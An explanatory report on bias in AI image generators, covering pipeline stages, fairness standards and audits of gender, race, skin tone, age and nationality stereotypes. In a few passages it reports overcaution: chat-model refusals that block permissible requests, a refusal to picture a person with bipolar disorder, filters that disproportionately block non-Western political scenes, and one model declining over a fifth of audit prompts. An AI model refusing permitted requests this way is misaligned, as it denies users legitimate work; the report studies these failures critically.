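# How AI image generators depict identity groups: stereotypes, diversity adjustments, refusals and menus

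## How a request for a person becomes a picture

AI image generators make pictures from written requests, called prompts. A picture of a person has to show a skin colour, an apparent age and sex, clothes and usually a background. Most prompts mention few of these, so the generator fills in the rest. Researchers who have counted the results find that generators depict some groups far more often than others and reduce some to caricature. Deployers, the companies and other bodies that offer the generators and set their rules, have responded by rewriting users' prompts, refusing certain requests and retraining models. Several of these remedies have also drawn complaints.

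Three prompts show how much a system may have to choose. "A doctor" is an unspecified prompt, meaning that it asks for a person without naming a gender, ethnicity or other identity, so the system has to choose them. "A Nigerian doctor" contains an identity label, a word that names a group. The label specifies nationality, but nationality isn't directly visible, so the system still has to choose what will make the doctor look Nigerian (skin, dress, a street in Lagos), along with most of what "a doctor" left open. "A poster with every pride flag" needs no people, but the system has to choose which flags and versions to include, because there is no official register of pride flags and several have rival versions.

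### The stages of the system

When a user types "a doctor" into a chat assistant, the chat model, which is the language model that carries on the conversation, handles the words first and can pass the request on or decline it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) measured the effect of these refusals. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. In conversations that outside testers had written to provoke forbidden images, the later filters alone allowed 94.1% of permissible requests. Adding chat-model refusals lowered that figure to 85.6%, while the score for avoiding forbidden output rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%. On prompts that reflected real-world use, the share of permissible requests allowed fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Over-refusal, which means declining a request that the deployer's own rules allow, seems to affect mainly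 requests that come close to a sensitive subject, as requests with identity words often do. A deployer can change which requests the chat model declines by retraining it or rewording its instructions.

The chat side of the system now also composes more of the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which a reasoning model searches the web, develops a basic prompt and can produce several images from it. If a user asks for a picture of a doctor, the reasoning model may therefore specify who the doctor is in words before image generation starts.

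Next, a language model rewrites the prompt, replacing "a doctor" with a longer description. People who use the web version normally cannot see the new text or switch this step off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, isolated this step in three commercial generators, DALL-E-3, Imagen-4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", repeated each one for 31 combinations of language and place, and collected the rewritten versions. To test whether rewriting caused stereotypes, they gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image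 models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. The main test covered four English-language contexts and one rewriter, with a smaller check on Switzerland, so it is stronger evidence that rewriting can add stereotypes than of how large the effect is elsewhere.

Deployers can intervene most easily at the rewriting step, because a new instruction to the rewriter takes effect immediately, without retraining. The rewriter can specify a woman or darker skin as readily as any other detail, and OpenAI came to use it this way in its DALL·E models.

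The text encoder then turns the final wording into embeddings, lists of numbers that place related words and images near one another. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of research from 2022 to 2025, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) call the encoder the first entry point for bias, because if "doctor" is closest to male embeddings, the picture is skewed towards men from the start. Tests on the open model Stable Diffusion in *LightFair* (2025) fit that account, with the encoder introducing a bias and the image network enlarging it. *DebFilter* (2026) gives a similar explanation and attributes part of the enlargement to guidance, the mechanism that pulls the picture towards the prompt.

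Many newer generators use a full language model at this stage, together with a hidden instruction, the system prompt, on how to interpret the user's words. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators with four of the older design on 1,024 prompts, with ten images per prompt, and found a stronger demographic skew in the newer kind. The eight models differ in many ways besides the encoder, so this comparison alone does not show that the encoder causes the skew. In a more informative test, the researchers removed only the system prompt. The embeddings' associations with gender weakened, while their similarity to the original prompt barely changed. A deployer can easily edit a system prompt, whereas changing the encoder requires retraining it or mathematically correcting its output.

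How an image model uses the embedding depends on the model's type. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real pictures and teaching a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a figure emerges, with the embedding guiding every step. Starting from different noise produces a different doctor from the same learned distribution.

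OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 work by diffusion. The generator that the company built into ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, which means that it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence, predicting each piece from the request and the pieces already in place. Because the image generator is part of the chat model, anything that model has learned from text can shape the picture directly. OpenAI still runs filters before and after generation, and Urman and colleagues found that its later GPT-Image-1.5 still has a rewriting step in front of it.

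Image models of every type learn the imbalances in their training pictures and may exaggerate them. The survey by Smith and colleagues cites Seshadri and colleagues (2024), who found that women made up about 10% of the images generated for "engineer" but 25% of the training set. A model that favours the most probable engineer will draw the majority more often than it appears in the training data. Smith and colleagues also suspect that compression contributes. Many diffusion models work on a reduced version of the image, and the reduction may discard fine detail that was rare in training, such as particular skin tones or facial structures. This is plausible, but the survey cites no measurement of the loss. At this stage, a deployer's options are new training data or further training, which are both slow and unavailable to anyone who only rents access to the model.

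The last step is to filter the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before generation, followed by a monitor that examines the input text and images and the output picture. A filter can remove a group from view if its categories of sexual, hateful or political content catch that group's bodies, clothes or names more often than others', though it cannot turn a male doctor into a female one. Urman and colleagues found something similar when the safeguards of DALL-E-3 and GPT-Image-1.5 disproportionately blocked political scenes set in non-Western or authoritarian places, even after five retries, while Imagen-4 blocked nothing. The deployer sets the categories and thresholds. OpenAI's card gives results for sexual content, hate, violence and several other categories, but no figures on who appears in the pictures.

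### Kinds of failure

Bias that enters at these stages takes different forms, and a remedy for one can fail to fix another. Smith and colleagues sort the biases described in the literature into six types, which cover most of what follows.

The most familiar pattern is a skewed default, in which the generator draws one group much more often than the rest when the prompt leaves a feature open. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, blended many outputs of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, into one composite portrait for each of 40 prompts, from "a judge" to "an orphan". Software classed six of the 40 portraits as women. A composite shows only the centre of a distribution, so a prompt that gives 60% men will probably still yield a male face. The count therefore shows which gender dominates, but not by how much. When a prompt names one feature, the others can still be skewed. Park and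 colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

Stereotyping ties a group to a role, trait, dress or setting that the prompt did not ask for. The survey's example comes from Bianchi and colleagues (2023), whose prompt "a person stealing" yielded dark-skinned figures. A head count can miss this, since a generator could draw equal numbers of light and dark faces overall and still put the dark ones in the crime scenes. It can also miss swapped roles within a picture, as when some models are asked for a boy feeding a woman and draw the woman feeding the boy.

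Homogenisation means drawing the members of a group as more alike than they are. Urman and colleagues measured it in the rewritten prompts. For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77% to 96% of prompts contained at least one word from a list of ten typical terms like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", whatever the topic. A chalet in one picture of Switzerland is not a fault, so homogenisation is visible only across the whole set.

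Image generators produce worse pictures of some groups. Baxter (2023) recorded white torsos with Black limbs, an error that counting faces would not detect. Requests for some groups produce no picture. When a user in a study by Mack and colleagues (2024) asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder", the system replied that the request might not follow its content policy.

### Three standards for who should appear

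Whether a default is skewed depends on what it is compared with, and people who complain about image generators don't all use the same comparison. One standard is equal shares, where each group appears equally often. Another is population shares, where each group appears as often as it does in some real population, such as a country's labour statistics. A third is fit to context, where the picture shows whoever the described scene implies. Smith and colleagues discuss the first two as demographic parity and proportional representation. Their third notion is equal image quality for every group, which concerns how well people are depicted when they appear.

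*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) scores a set of images by adding up the squared differences between each group's observed share and its target share, so a perfect match scores zero. For an occupation that is 25% female, a set of 50 images of women and 50 of men scores zero if the target is equal shares. The same set scores (0.50 − 0.25)² + (0.50 − 0.75)² = 0.125 if the target is the occupation's actual shares.

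| Women in 100 images | Error under equal shares | Error under population shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.320 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.125 |

No set can score zero in both columns. A compromise of 37 or 38 women misses each target by about 0.03. The first row also shows an awkward result: under population shares, a set with only ten women scores better than an even split, because 10 is closer to 25 than 50 is.

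Fit to context adds little for this occupation, since nothing in the job title implies a sex. For a historical scene, it is the strictest of the three standards. It requires all 100 pictures of a medieval pope to show men, so an even split gets half of them wrong, and a set with 25 women gets a quarter wrong. Population shares would also require all men if the population is past popes, but about half if it is people in general. An all-male set fails equal shares completely, so no set of pictures of the pope can satisfy both that standard and fit to context.

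*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the conflict between diversity instructions and historical accuracy. The study used 756 test cases, each pairing a historical event with a type of participant, and added instructions such as "from diverse gender / racial groups" to the prompts. DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 64.9% to between 56% and 57%. The model was often wrong even without these instructions, so much of the inaccuracy had other causes.

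One approach is to decide for each prompt how much variety the images should show. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 60 subjects. The researchers expect the full range of people for 20 of them, such as a farmer, and treat gender or race as given for the others, such as a pope or a samurai. Adobe's Firefly was the best at showing variety where the researchers expected it, but also the most likely to add it where they did not. Stable Diffusion 3.5 beat Firefly on both measures when the researchers used a language model to identify which attributes each prompt left open and then rewrote the prompt to match.

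Someone still has to decide what the context implies. The test treats the Roman legionary's race as given, though Rome recruited legionaries in North Africa, the Near East and Europe. Friedrich and colleagues call their own definitions one possible categorisation among many. *Synthetic History* (2025) says a factual baseline for broad periods and everyday activities "cannot be reliably established" in a study of its size, so it uses a language model's estimates instead.

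Population statistics don't cover every request either. They exist for doctors but not for "a happy person", so in such cases the system Nizam and Davis built uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user sets another target. Even for doctors, the user must choose between national and worldwide figures.

The main argument for equal shares is that images can change people's beliefs about who does what, as user studies cited by Smith and colleagues show. But an even split misrepresents most occupations, and someone who wants a realistic picture of a workforce can fairly object to it. Matching the statistics meets that objection but reproduces existing inequalities in every new picture. OpenAI declines to name a single "correct" balance and says its eventual goal is pictures that suit the user's location, which would amount to a local version of population shares or of fit to context.

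### Measuring a gap and setting a pass mark

A standard alone does not determine whether a generator is acceptable. Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, where a study names an ideal and measures the distance from it, from threshold fairness, where the study also states how much distance is tolerable. The table above sets no such limit, so it shows that an error of 0.045 is smaller than one of 0.125, but not whether either is acceptable.

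A band around the target would supply the missing rule. The survey cites Naik and Nushi (2023), who found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. *INFELM*, a TikTok study by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), is among the few to set an explicit pass mark. It uses the four-fifths rule, under which the rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the other group, and most of the nine generators it tested failed. The threshold depends on how the rule is written. If the target is equal shares, the ratio requires at least 45 women in 100 images, but Jin and colleagues write the rule as a difference of no more than 0.2 between the groups, which requires only 40.

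Few studies set such a threshold. Many are exploratory and don't claim that a generator is fair, and Smith and colleagues accept that this work can do without one. They are more critical of studies that claim a fix but report only that a gap has shrunk. Researchers who set a threshold also need to justify the target behind it, and Smith and colleagues find the usual targets "largely undefended". If a generator's true rate is 25% women, the number of women in a batch of 100 images will fall outside the range of 20 to 30 about one time in five, so a test that allows five points either side needs far more than 100 images per prompt before a failure is good evidence that the generator misses the target.

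### Perceived attributes and identity

All these scores depend on sorting the people in the pictures into groups, but those people have no nationality, sexuality or medical history to look up. Audits, which generate many images from fixed prompts and count what appears in them, therefore count perceived attributes. Google's evaluation in *Imagen 3* (2024) covers "perceived age, gender, and skin tone". Nizam and Davis put racial labels into their prompts because official statistics use them. They measure only skin tone in the output because they consider race a social category that varies from place to place and that nobody can reliably read from a face. They therefore cannot say whether a racial target was met, and do not claim to.

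Skin tone is easier to observe, but software still gets it wrong. A common method takes the average colour of a face and assigns the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk scale. Jin and colleagues show that tones 5 and 6 are the nearest match for most of the colour space, so very different faces are placed in the middle of the scale, and poor lighting adds to the errors. Ding and colleagues found that portraits for criminal and marginalised roles had darker skin. They also matched faces to the nearest tone, though in a colour space closer to human vision, so the exact tones they report call for some caution, but the overall shift towards darker skin calls for less.

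The classifier that Wan and colleagues used leaves people out because it has only seven racial groups and two genders. A nonbinary person, for example, cannot appear in its results. Sexuality, most nationalities and many disabilities have no facial feature to classify, and a generator that has to make the identity visible will tend to add a marker, such as a flag, a turban or a wheelchair. An audit that identifies disabled people by their wheelchairs will count a disabled person drawn without one as not disabled.

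## What generators draw when no identity is named

Researchers prompt image generators for "a person" to find out whom they draw by default. For an early study, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), Ghosh and Caliskan used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures of "a person" and 50 more for each of a series of prompts that named a gender, continent or country. They scored the similarity between sets of pictures, up to a maximum of 1, using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into embeddings. The pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of a man (0.64), followed by a woman (0.59) and a nonbinary person (0.41). They were also much more similar to pictures of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68) than from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41), although most of the world's people live in Asia.

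A gap of 0.05 between the scores for men and women doesn't show how many of the 50 people looked male, and CLIP has biases of its own. Ghosh and Caliskan also compared pictures by eye, and their judgements closely matched the scores. Later audits count people directly, which makes the results easier to interpret, though the choice of statistic can still hide much of the detail.

### OpenAI's figures for 4o image generation

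OpenAI's March 2025 system card for 4o image generation, the generator it had just built into ChatGPT, compares the new system with DALL·E 3. The prompts described individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and sorted the people in the pictures by gender, race and skin tone.

| Share of people shown | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
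|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |

OpenAI concludes that 4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics, and acknowledges that 4o still favours men. The racial mix changed a lot, but some groups that DALL·E 3 had underrepresented didn't gain. Most of the drop in the white share went to Black people, while the East Asian share fell by more than two thirds. Southeast Asian people and the "very dark" skin category were at 0% for both systems.

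The gender figure for individuals changed by only seven points. A generator could produce 79% men by drawing men 79% of the time for every prompt, or by drawing only men for 79% of prompts and only women for the rest. In the second case, someone who asks for a doctor 20 times may get 20 men. Because the figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, OpenAI puts more weight on two other statistics.

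### Entropy and heterogeneous outputs

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of pictures divides between categories. For two genders, where p is the share of men, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An even split scores 1, and a set with only one gender scores 0. For individuals, 4o's split of 79 to 21 would score about 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27. DALL·E 3's split of 86 to 14 would score 0.58, but OpenAI reports 0.17.

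The card doesn't explain the difference, but OpenAI probably calculated the entropy of each prompt's pictures separately and then averaged the results. This average can't exceed the entropy of the pooled pictures, and it is lower whenever the gender mix differs between prompts. The second generator above would score 0.74 on the pooled pictures and 0 on the average. At 0.27, 4o is closer to that generator than to one that varies gender within each prompt.

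If this reading is right, some prompts must also have produced mostly women. Women made up 21% of the people, but an average entropy of 0.27 means that at most 13.5% of the pictures can show the minority gender for their own prompt. OpenAI doesn't list its prompts, so outsiders can't check which ones produced mostly women, but a small test of another generator gives a hint. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that when Midjourney drew 67 occupations with no gender specified, it produced a woman for 11 of them. Official US labour figures covered eight of those 11, and in seven of the eight most workers are women.

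OpenAI's other statistic, the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, is the share of prompts whose 20 pictures include more than one gender. This is an easy test, because even a model that draws men 95% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of drawing at least one woman in 20 tries. Even so, only 46% of the prompts for individuals produced more than one gender with 4o, up from 35% with DALL·E 3.

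Uniform prompts have zero entropy, so the 46% that did pass must average about 0.59 to bring the overall average to 0.27. That is roughly the entropy of a 17-to-3 split. Someone who repeatedly asks this system for a particular kind of person will therefore usually see one gender every time, or nearly every time.

4o seems to vary race from one image of a doctor to the next, while the doctor's gender depends largely on the prompt. With seven racial categories and a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of 4o's pooled shares for individuals is about 0.53, compared with the 0.36 OpenAI reports. That gap is much smaller than the one for gender, and 85% of prompts produced more than one race.

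4o's pictures of groups score much better, with a gender entropy of 0.95 and more than one gender for every prompt. The second result is partly due to the number of people drawn, since twenty pictures of three people contain 60 people. A model that drew men 95% of the time, choosing each person independently, would still show more than one gender for about 95% of prompts. DALL·E 3's score for groups was 95%. The entropy figure is better evidence that 4o mixes men and women within groups.

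### Four neutral prompts

To avoid the stereotypes that come with occupations, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used only the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 pictures per prompt with each of two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for 3,200 in all. The study used the versions available through the companies' APIs in late January 2026, with default settings. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, then estimated each person's gender, race and age.

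The program classified 96.4% of the people as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT's. The two models had opposite gender defaults.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
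| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

GPT's overall figure of 70.6% men depends heavily on which of the four prompts are included. Leaving out "someone" would raise it to 85%. Including only "a person" and "someone", probably the most ordinary of the four phrases, would lower it to 46%, close to an even split.

Entropy in these data also depends heavily on how the results are averaged. GPT's pictures score 0.87 when pooled across its four prompts, but averaging the prompts' separate scores gives 0.57. Pooling the two models gives 61.5% women and an entropy of 0.96, which looks close to perfect balance even though each model is strongly skewed.

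Balestri suggests that Gemini's tendency to generate women may come from an attempt to correct an earlier default to men, and that GPT's output may be closer to its uncorrected training data. This is a guess, because the study treats both models as black boxes. If Google did adjust Gemini for diversity, it did little for race, since 95.9% of the people Gemini generated were white.

### Measuring skin tone

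A photograph of a light-skinned person at sunset can contain darker pixels than one of a darker-skinned person in a bright studio, so Balestri's method tries to remove the effect of lighting before measuring skin. It evens out the contrast, blends the result with the original, and then uses the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. It then locates the face and selects the forehead, cheeks, nose and jaw, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It groups the remaining pixels into four clusters by colour and averages the largest clusters, so that highlights and deep shadows count for less. Finally, it matches the average to the nearest tone on each of three scales.

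On the Monk skin tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), GPT's averages for the four prompts are between 3.4 and 3.9, and Gemini's are between 4.2 and 5.1. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, about nine in ten of the people GPT draws fall into the two lightest types.

Gemini's pictures of "a person" are harder to interpret. About 71% of them fall into the third Fitzpatrick type or darker, yet DeepFace classed at least 84% of them as white. These results are compatible because many white people have skin of the third type, but "96% white" doesn't mean that 96% of the people pictured have pale skin. The Monk scores for this prompt also cluster tightly around 5, one of the two tones to which nearest-match methods assign most of the colour space, as Jin and colleagues found.

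In both models, women had darker measured skin than men, but make-up also affects the results. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush and other warm make-up, which the mask doesn't remove, while the men more often appeared in flat or cool light. Some of this difference may therefore be cosmetic, and so may some of the difference between the models, since one draws mostly women and the other mostly men. The white reference can also fail when the brightest part of the background isn't white, as with a yellow wall.

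DeepFace also has only two gender labels, as did the classifier that Wan and colleagues used. All of Balestri's prompts contained "photorealistic", which may steer a model towards the kind of portrait that carries this label online. Balestri ran no prompts without the word, so its effect is unknown.

GPT's 96.9% white people can't be compared directly with the 67% that OpenAI reported ten months earlier to conclude that its generators got worse, because the figures come from different models, prompts and labelling methods. OpenAI's prompts included occupations and moods, while Balestri's used only bare words for a human. OpenAI also seems to have tested DALL·E 3 and 4o from within a chat, since a footnote mentions prompts for which the chat model never called DALL·E 3, whereas Balestri used the developer interface. The two sets of labels come from separate pipelines, and nobody has run both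 on the same pictures.

### How wording and language change the default

GPT's reversal on "someone" is extreme, but other generators also respond to small changes in a prompt. In the Midjourney test, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* compared prompts that named an occupation with prompts that described the same role. Midjourney drew men 82.1% of the time when the occupation was named and 65.7% of the time when it was described. The difference is 11 pictures out of 67, with one picture per prompt, so its exact size is uncertain.

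*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared successive versions of Stable Diffusion and found that sensitivity to phrasing rose from a score of 9.6 for version 1.5 to 13.3 for version 3 Medium. The newest version was less biased on average, but that improvement may not apply to a particular user's phrasing, and a developer who tests only one phrasing could easily mistake a lucky choice of words for progress. The share of white people also rose slightly across the versions, so gender and race didn't improve together.

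Changing the prompt's language can also move gender balance and racial balance in opposite directions. *BAFIS* (2026) tested occupations in English and German and found less gender bias with German prompts in every category of work except service and hospitality. But with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the proportion of white faces rose by about 30% when the prompts switched from English to German. Some increase might be right if the goal is to match population shares and a German prompt implies a scene in Germany, but it would be a step backwards if the goal is equal shares.

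### Audits of the 2026 models

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would use entropy and heterogeneous outputs as key metrics of its progress on gender. Its 2026 cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April) and Images 2.5 (September) give no figures on who appears in the pictures. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) gave the share of prompts that produced only one category of age, gender or skin tone. All three shares were lower than for Imagen 2, and the largest drop was from 50% to about 15%. Neither Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) nor its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) contains such figures. The companies may still measure representation internally, but users have to rely on outside audits to know whether the defaults have changed.

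*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested Google's Imagen 4 and GPT Image 2, which is from the same generation as ChatGPT Images 2.0. It used 25 prompts taken from the lecture topics of university courses, such as a software engineer debugging a project. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, and two people labelled the results.

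Among GPT Image 2's pictures of a single person, 125 of 134 (93%) showed men. All nine women came from prompts about user interfaces. All 64 pictures of someone programming alone and all 20 of someone debugging showed men. About 74% of computer science bachelor's students in the United States are men, so 93% is too high even for someone who wants the pictures to match that population. Imagen 4 drew men in 76% of its single-person pictures, which is close to the student figure. But ten of its 18 women came from prompts about using AI, for which it drew only women and GPT Image 2 drew only men.

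In images of one person, the researchers classed the person as light-skinned in 84% of GPT Image 2's images and about 95% of Imagen 4's. Groups were again more mixed. Men made up 52% of the people in GPT Image 2's groups and 64% in Imagen 4's.

OpenAI's figures for 4o showed the same contrast between individuals and groups. One plausible explanation is that a model can show a varied team within one picture, as pictures of teams in its training data may often do. A picture of one engineer usually shows only the more probable gender. Neither study tested this explanation.

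*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit for race. It tested the cheaper, faster versions of Imagen 4, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux with 150 prompts and 100 pictures per prompt. The prompts named no race, only an occupation, an American place or a surname for which the US census has racial figures.

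The study measures how far the racial makeup of the pictures is from the census by adding up the absolute differences in each race's share and halving the total. A score of 0.31 means that 31 of every 100 pictures would have to show someone of another race to match the census. Flux and Imagen both averaged 0.31, and Stable Diffusion averaged 0.45.

All three models drew too few Black people compared with the census. Imagen drew only 172 in 15,000 pictures, even though the researchers had included places, surnames and occupations with large Black populations, and it fell short of the census share wherever that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, largely because it drew many Asian people and fewer white people, which would bring it closer to the world's population than to that of the United States. However, it scored best on skin tone, producing the darkest and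 most varied tones. Mucher and colleagues decline to define an unbiased model, and ask whether a generator should reflect the fact that only 5% of American lawyers are Black.

A chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled race, and its labels were checked against those of two human raters on 300 pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters agreed with each other at 0.79 and with the model at 0.72 on average. Agreement was only 0.46 for the Hispanic category, which the model often chose for faces that the raters considered white. The shortage of Black people in Imagen's output is too large for such errors to explain, but the Hispanic figures deserve little weight.

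Refusals can distort audits of newer Google models. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) returned no image for 21.2% of requests, so its bias score covers a different set of prompts than the other models' scores do.

### Age and attractiveness

A generator has to supply an age as well as a gender and race. In Balestri's study, the people in Gemini's images had an average estimated age of 26.5, compared with 31.7 for GPT, and children and old people were rare.

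The people in these images also tend to be good-looking. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. For the study, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces, alongside photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points, with GPT Image 2 1.81 points higher. The human raters still saw a gap in Nano Banana 2, although automated scores had suggested that the gap was shrinking in newer models and had disappeared in that one.

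This default can affect how people judge others. In a second experiment, 570 participants assessed job applicants. Those who saw profiles with AI-generated faces among the real candidates recommended 72.5% of the real candidates for interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw only photographs. The researchers had picked eight especially attractive generated faces, so the effect of ordinary output is probably smaller. The generated faces also differed from the photographs in polish and other ways, so attractiveness may not have been the cause.

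### Do models exaggerate their training data?

In Smith and colleagues' survey, women make up 25% of engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the output, which suggests that image generators exaggerate the imbalance in their training data. These figures come from Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), who argue in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that most of the apparent exaggeration comes from comparing unlike things.

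Amplification here means the increase in distance from an even split. For the engineers, it is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50|, or 15 percentage points. Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew of its training data by an average of 12.57 points across 62 occupations, with 500 pictures for each of four prompts per occupation.

But the captions in the training data don't resemble the prompts. A test prompt asks for "a photo of the face of an engineer", while a caption might describe a smiling young female mechanic inspecting a car. Caption writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions specified gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A prompt without a gender word therefore resembles captions whose pictures show a smaller share of women than the training data as a whole. For engineers, 10% of the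 pictures with such captions showed women, the same share as in the output, so the amplification disappears when the output is compared with only those pictures.

Across all the occupations, removing captions with gender words reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points. Selecting captions close to the prompts in wording and meaning reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, almost no amplification remained.

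Some of the gap remains after matching, and its size depends on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone, but still 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone. The analysis also leaves out occupations where the majority gender changed between training data and output. The enlargement of bias inside the image model that *LightFair* and *DebFilter* describe may therefore still explain some of the gap, but much less than the raw comparison suggests.

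The result changes the likely remedy, though the output is just as skewed. If the model has learned that an engineer with no stated gender is usually a man, then adding gender words to prompts, or writing more consistent captions for the training pictures, should correct much of the skew. If the image model itself enlarges the skew, developers need to change how it generates pictures. Seshadri and colleagues could distinguish these two causes because Stable Diffusion's training captions were public. OpenAI and Google describe the data behind their current generators only in general terms, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

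## What generators draw when a nationality or ethnicity is named

Researchers test what a generator associates with the word "Nigerian" by swapping it for other identity labels in an otherwise identical prompt. They generate several pictures for each label and compare the sets. Since only the label changes, a consistent difference between two sets must come from it.

### A fixed sentence and a list of labels

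In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 with "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". They took the ethnicities from the US census, added synonyms such as "African American" for "Black", and included the option of naming no ethnicity. The 17 options for ethnicity and four for gender made 68 prompts. Each model produced ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 2,040. The words "at work" made these pictures comparable with a second set, which showed 146 occupations with no gender or ethnicity named in the prompts.

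To avoid assigning a race to people who don't exist, the researchers converted the 2,040 identity pictures into embeddings and sorted them into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They described each cluster by the labels in the prompts that produced its pictures, then matched every occupation picture to a cluster. About 40% of the occupation pictures matched a single cluster, which came mostly from prompts for white men or for people with no stated gender or ethnicity.

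Black workers make up 22.1% of the workforce in the 20% of occupations where their share is highest. For those occupations, 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and only 4.5% of DALL·E 2's fell into clusters where "Black" was a leading label. These percentages measure how many pictures resemble what the three generators draw when a prompt says "Black", not how many show Black people. One of the clusters also contains many pictures from prompts for Southeast Asian, Indigenous and multiracial people. If a generator draws a group as a caricature, a realistic picture of someone from that group may fall into another cluster.

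Clustering also can't show which differences are stereotypes. Luccioni and colleagues noticed the many Native American headdresses only when they browsed the pictures with a visual search tool. To count such features, researchers need a list of what to look for.

### Telling a stereotype from an ordinary feature

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) took the stereotypes in *ViSAGe* from SeeGULL, an earlier written collection of nearly 7,000. Each entry pairs a nationality with an attribute, such as Mexicans with "sombrero" or Germans with "practical". Many attributes can't appear in a picture, so three annotators rated whether an image could show each of the 1,994 distinct attributes. The researchers kept the 385 that all three agreed an image could show, which included "sombrero" but not "kind". They also kept "poor", because a viewer can infer it from clothes and surroundings.

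Stable Diffusion 1.4 then drew 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities. Annotators saw each picture next to a list of attributes but weren't told the nationality. Half of the attributes were stereotypes about that nationality, and the other half were chosen at random from visual attributes that SeeGULL doesn't link to it. The annotators ticked the attributes they saw and drew a box around the evidence. The random half shows how often they would tick an attribute with no known connection to the nationality.

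By this method, a feature counts as a stereotype only if people already associate it with the group, however common it is in the pictures. If every picture of a Swede had a grey background, for example, the background wouldn't count without that association.

On average, the stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as the random ones. For Nigerians, they were 27 times as likely. The ratio was infinite for Togolese, Zimbabweans, Swedes and Danes because the annotators found none of the random attributes in those pictures. This makes the ratio a bad way to rank nationalities, since it can be infinite even for a group whose pictures contain few stereotypes. About half of the pictures of Bangladeshis showed someone the annotators considered poor.

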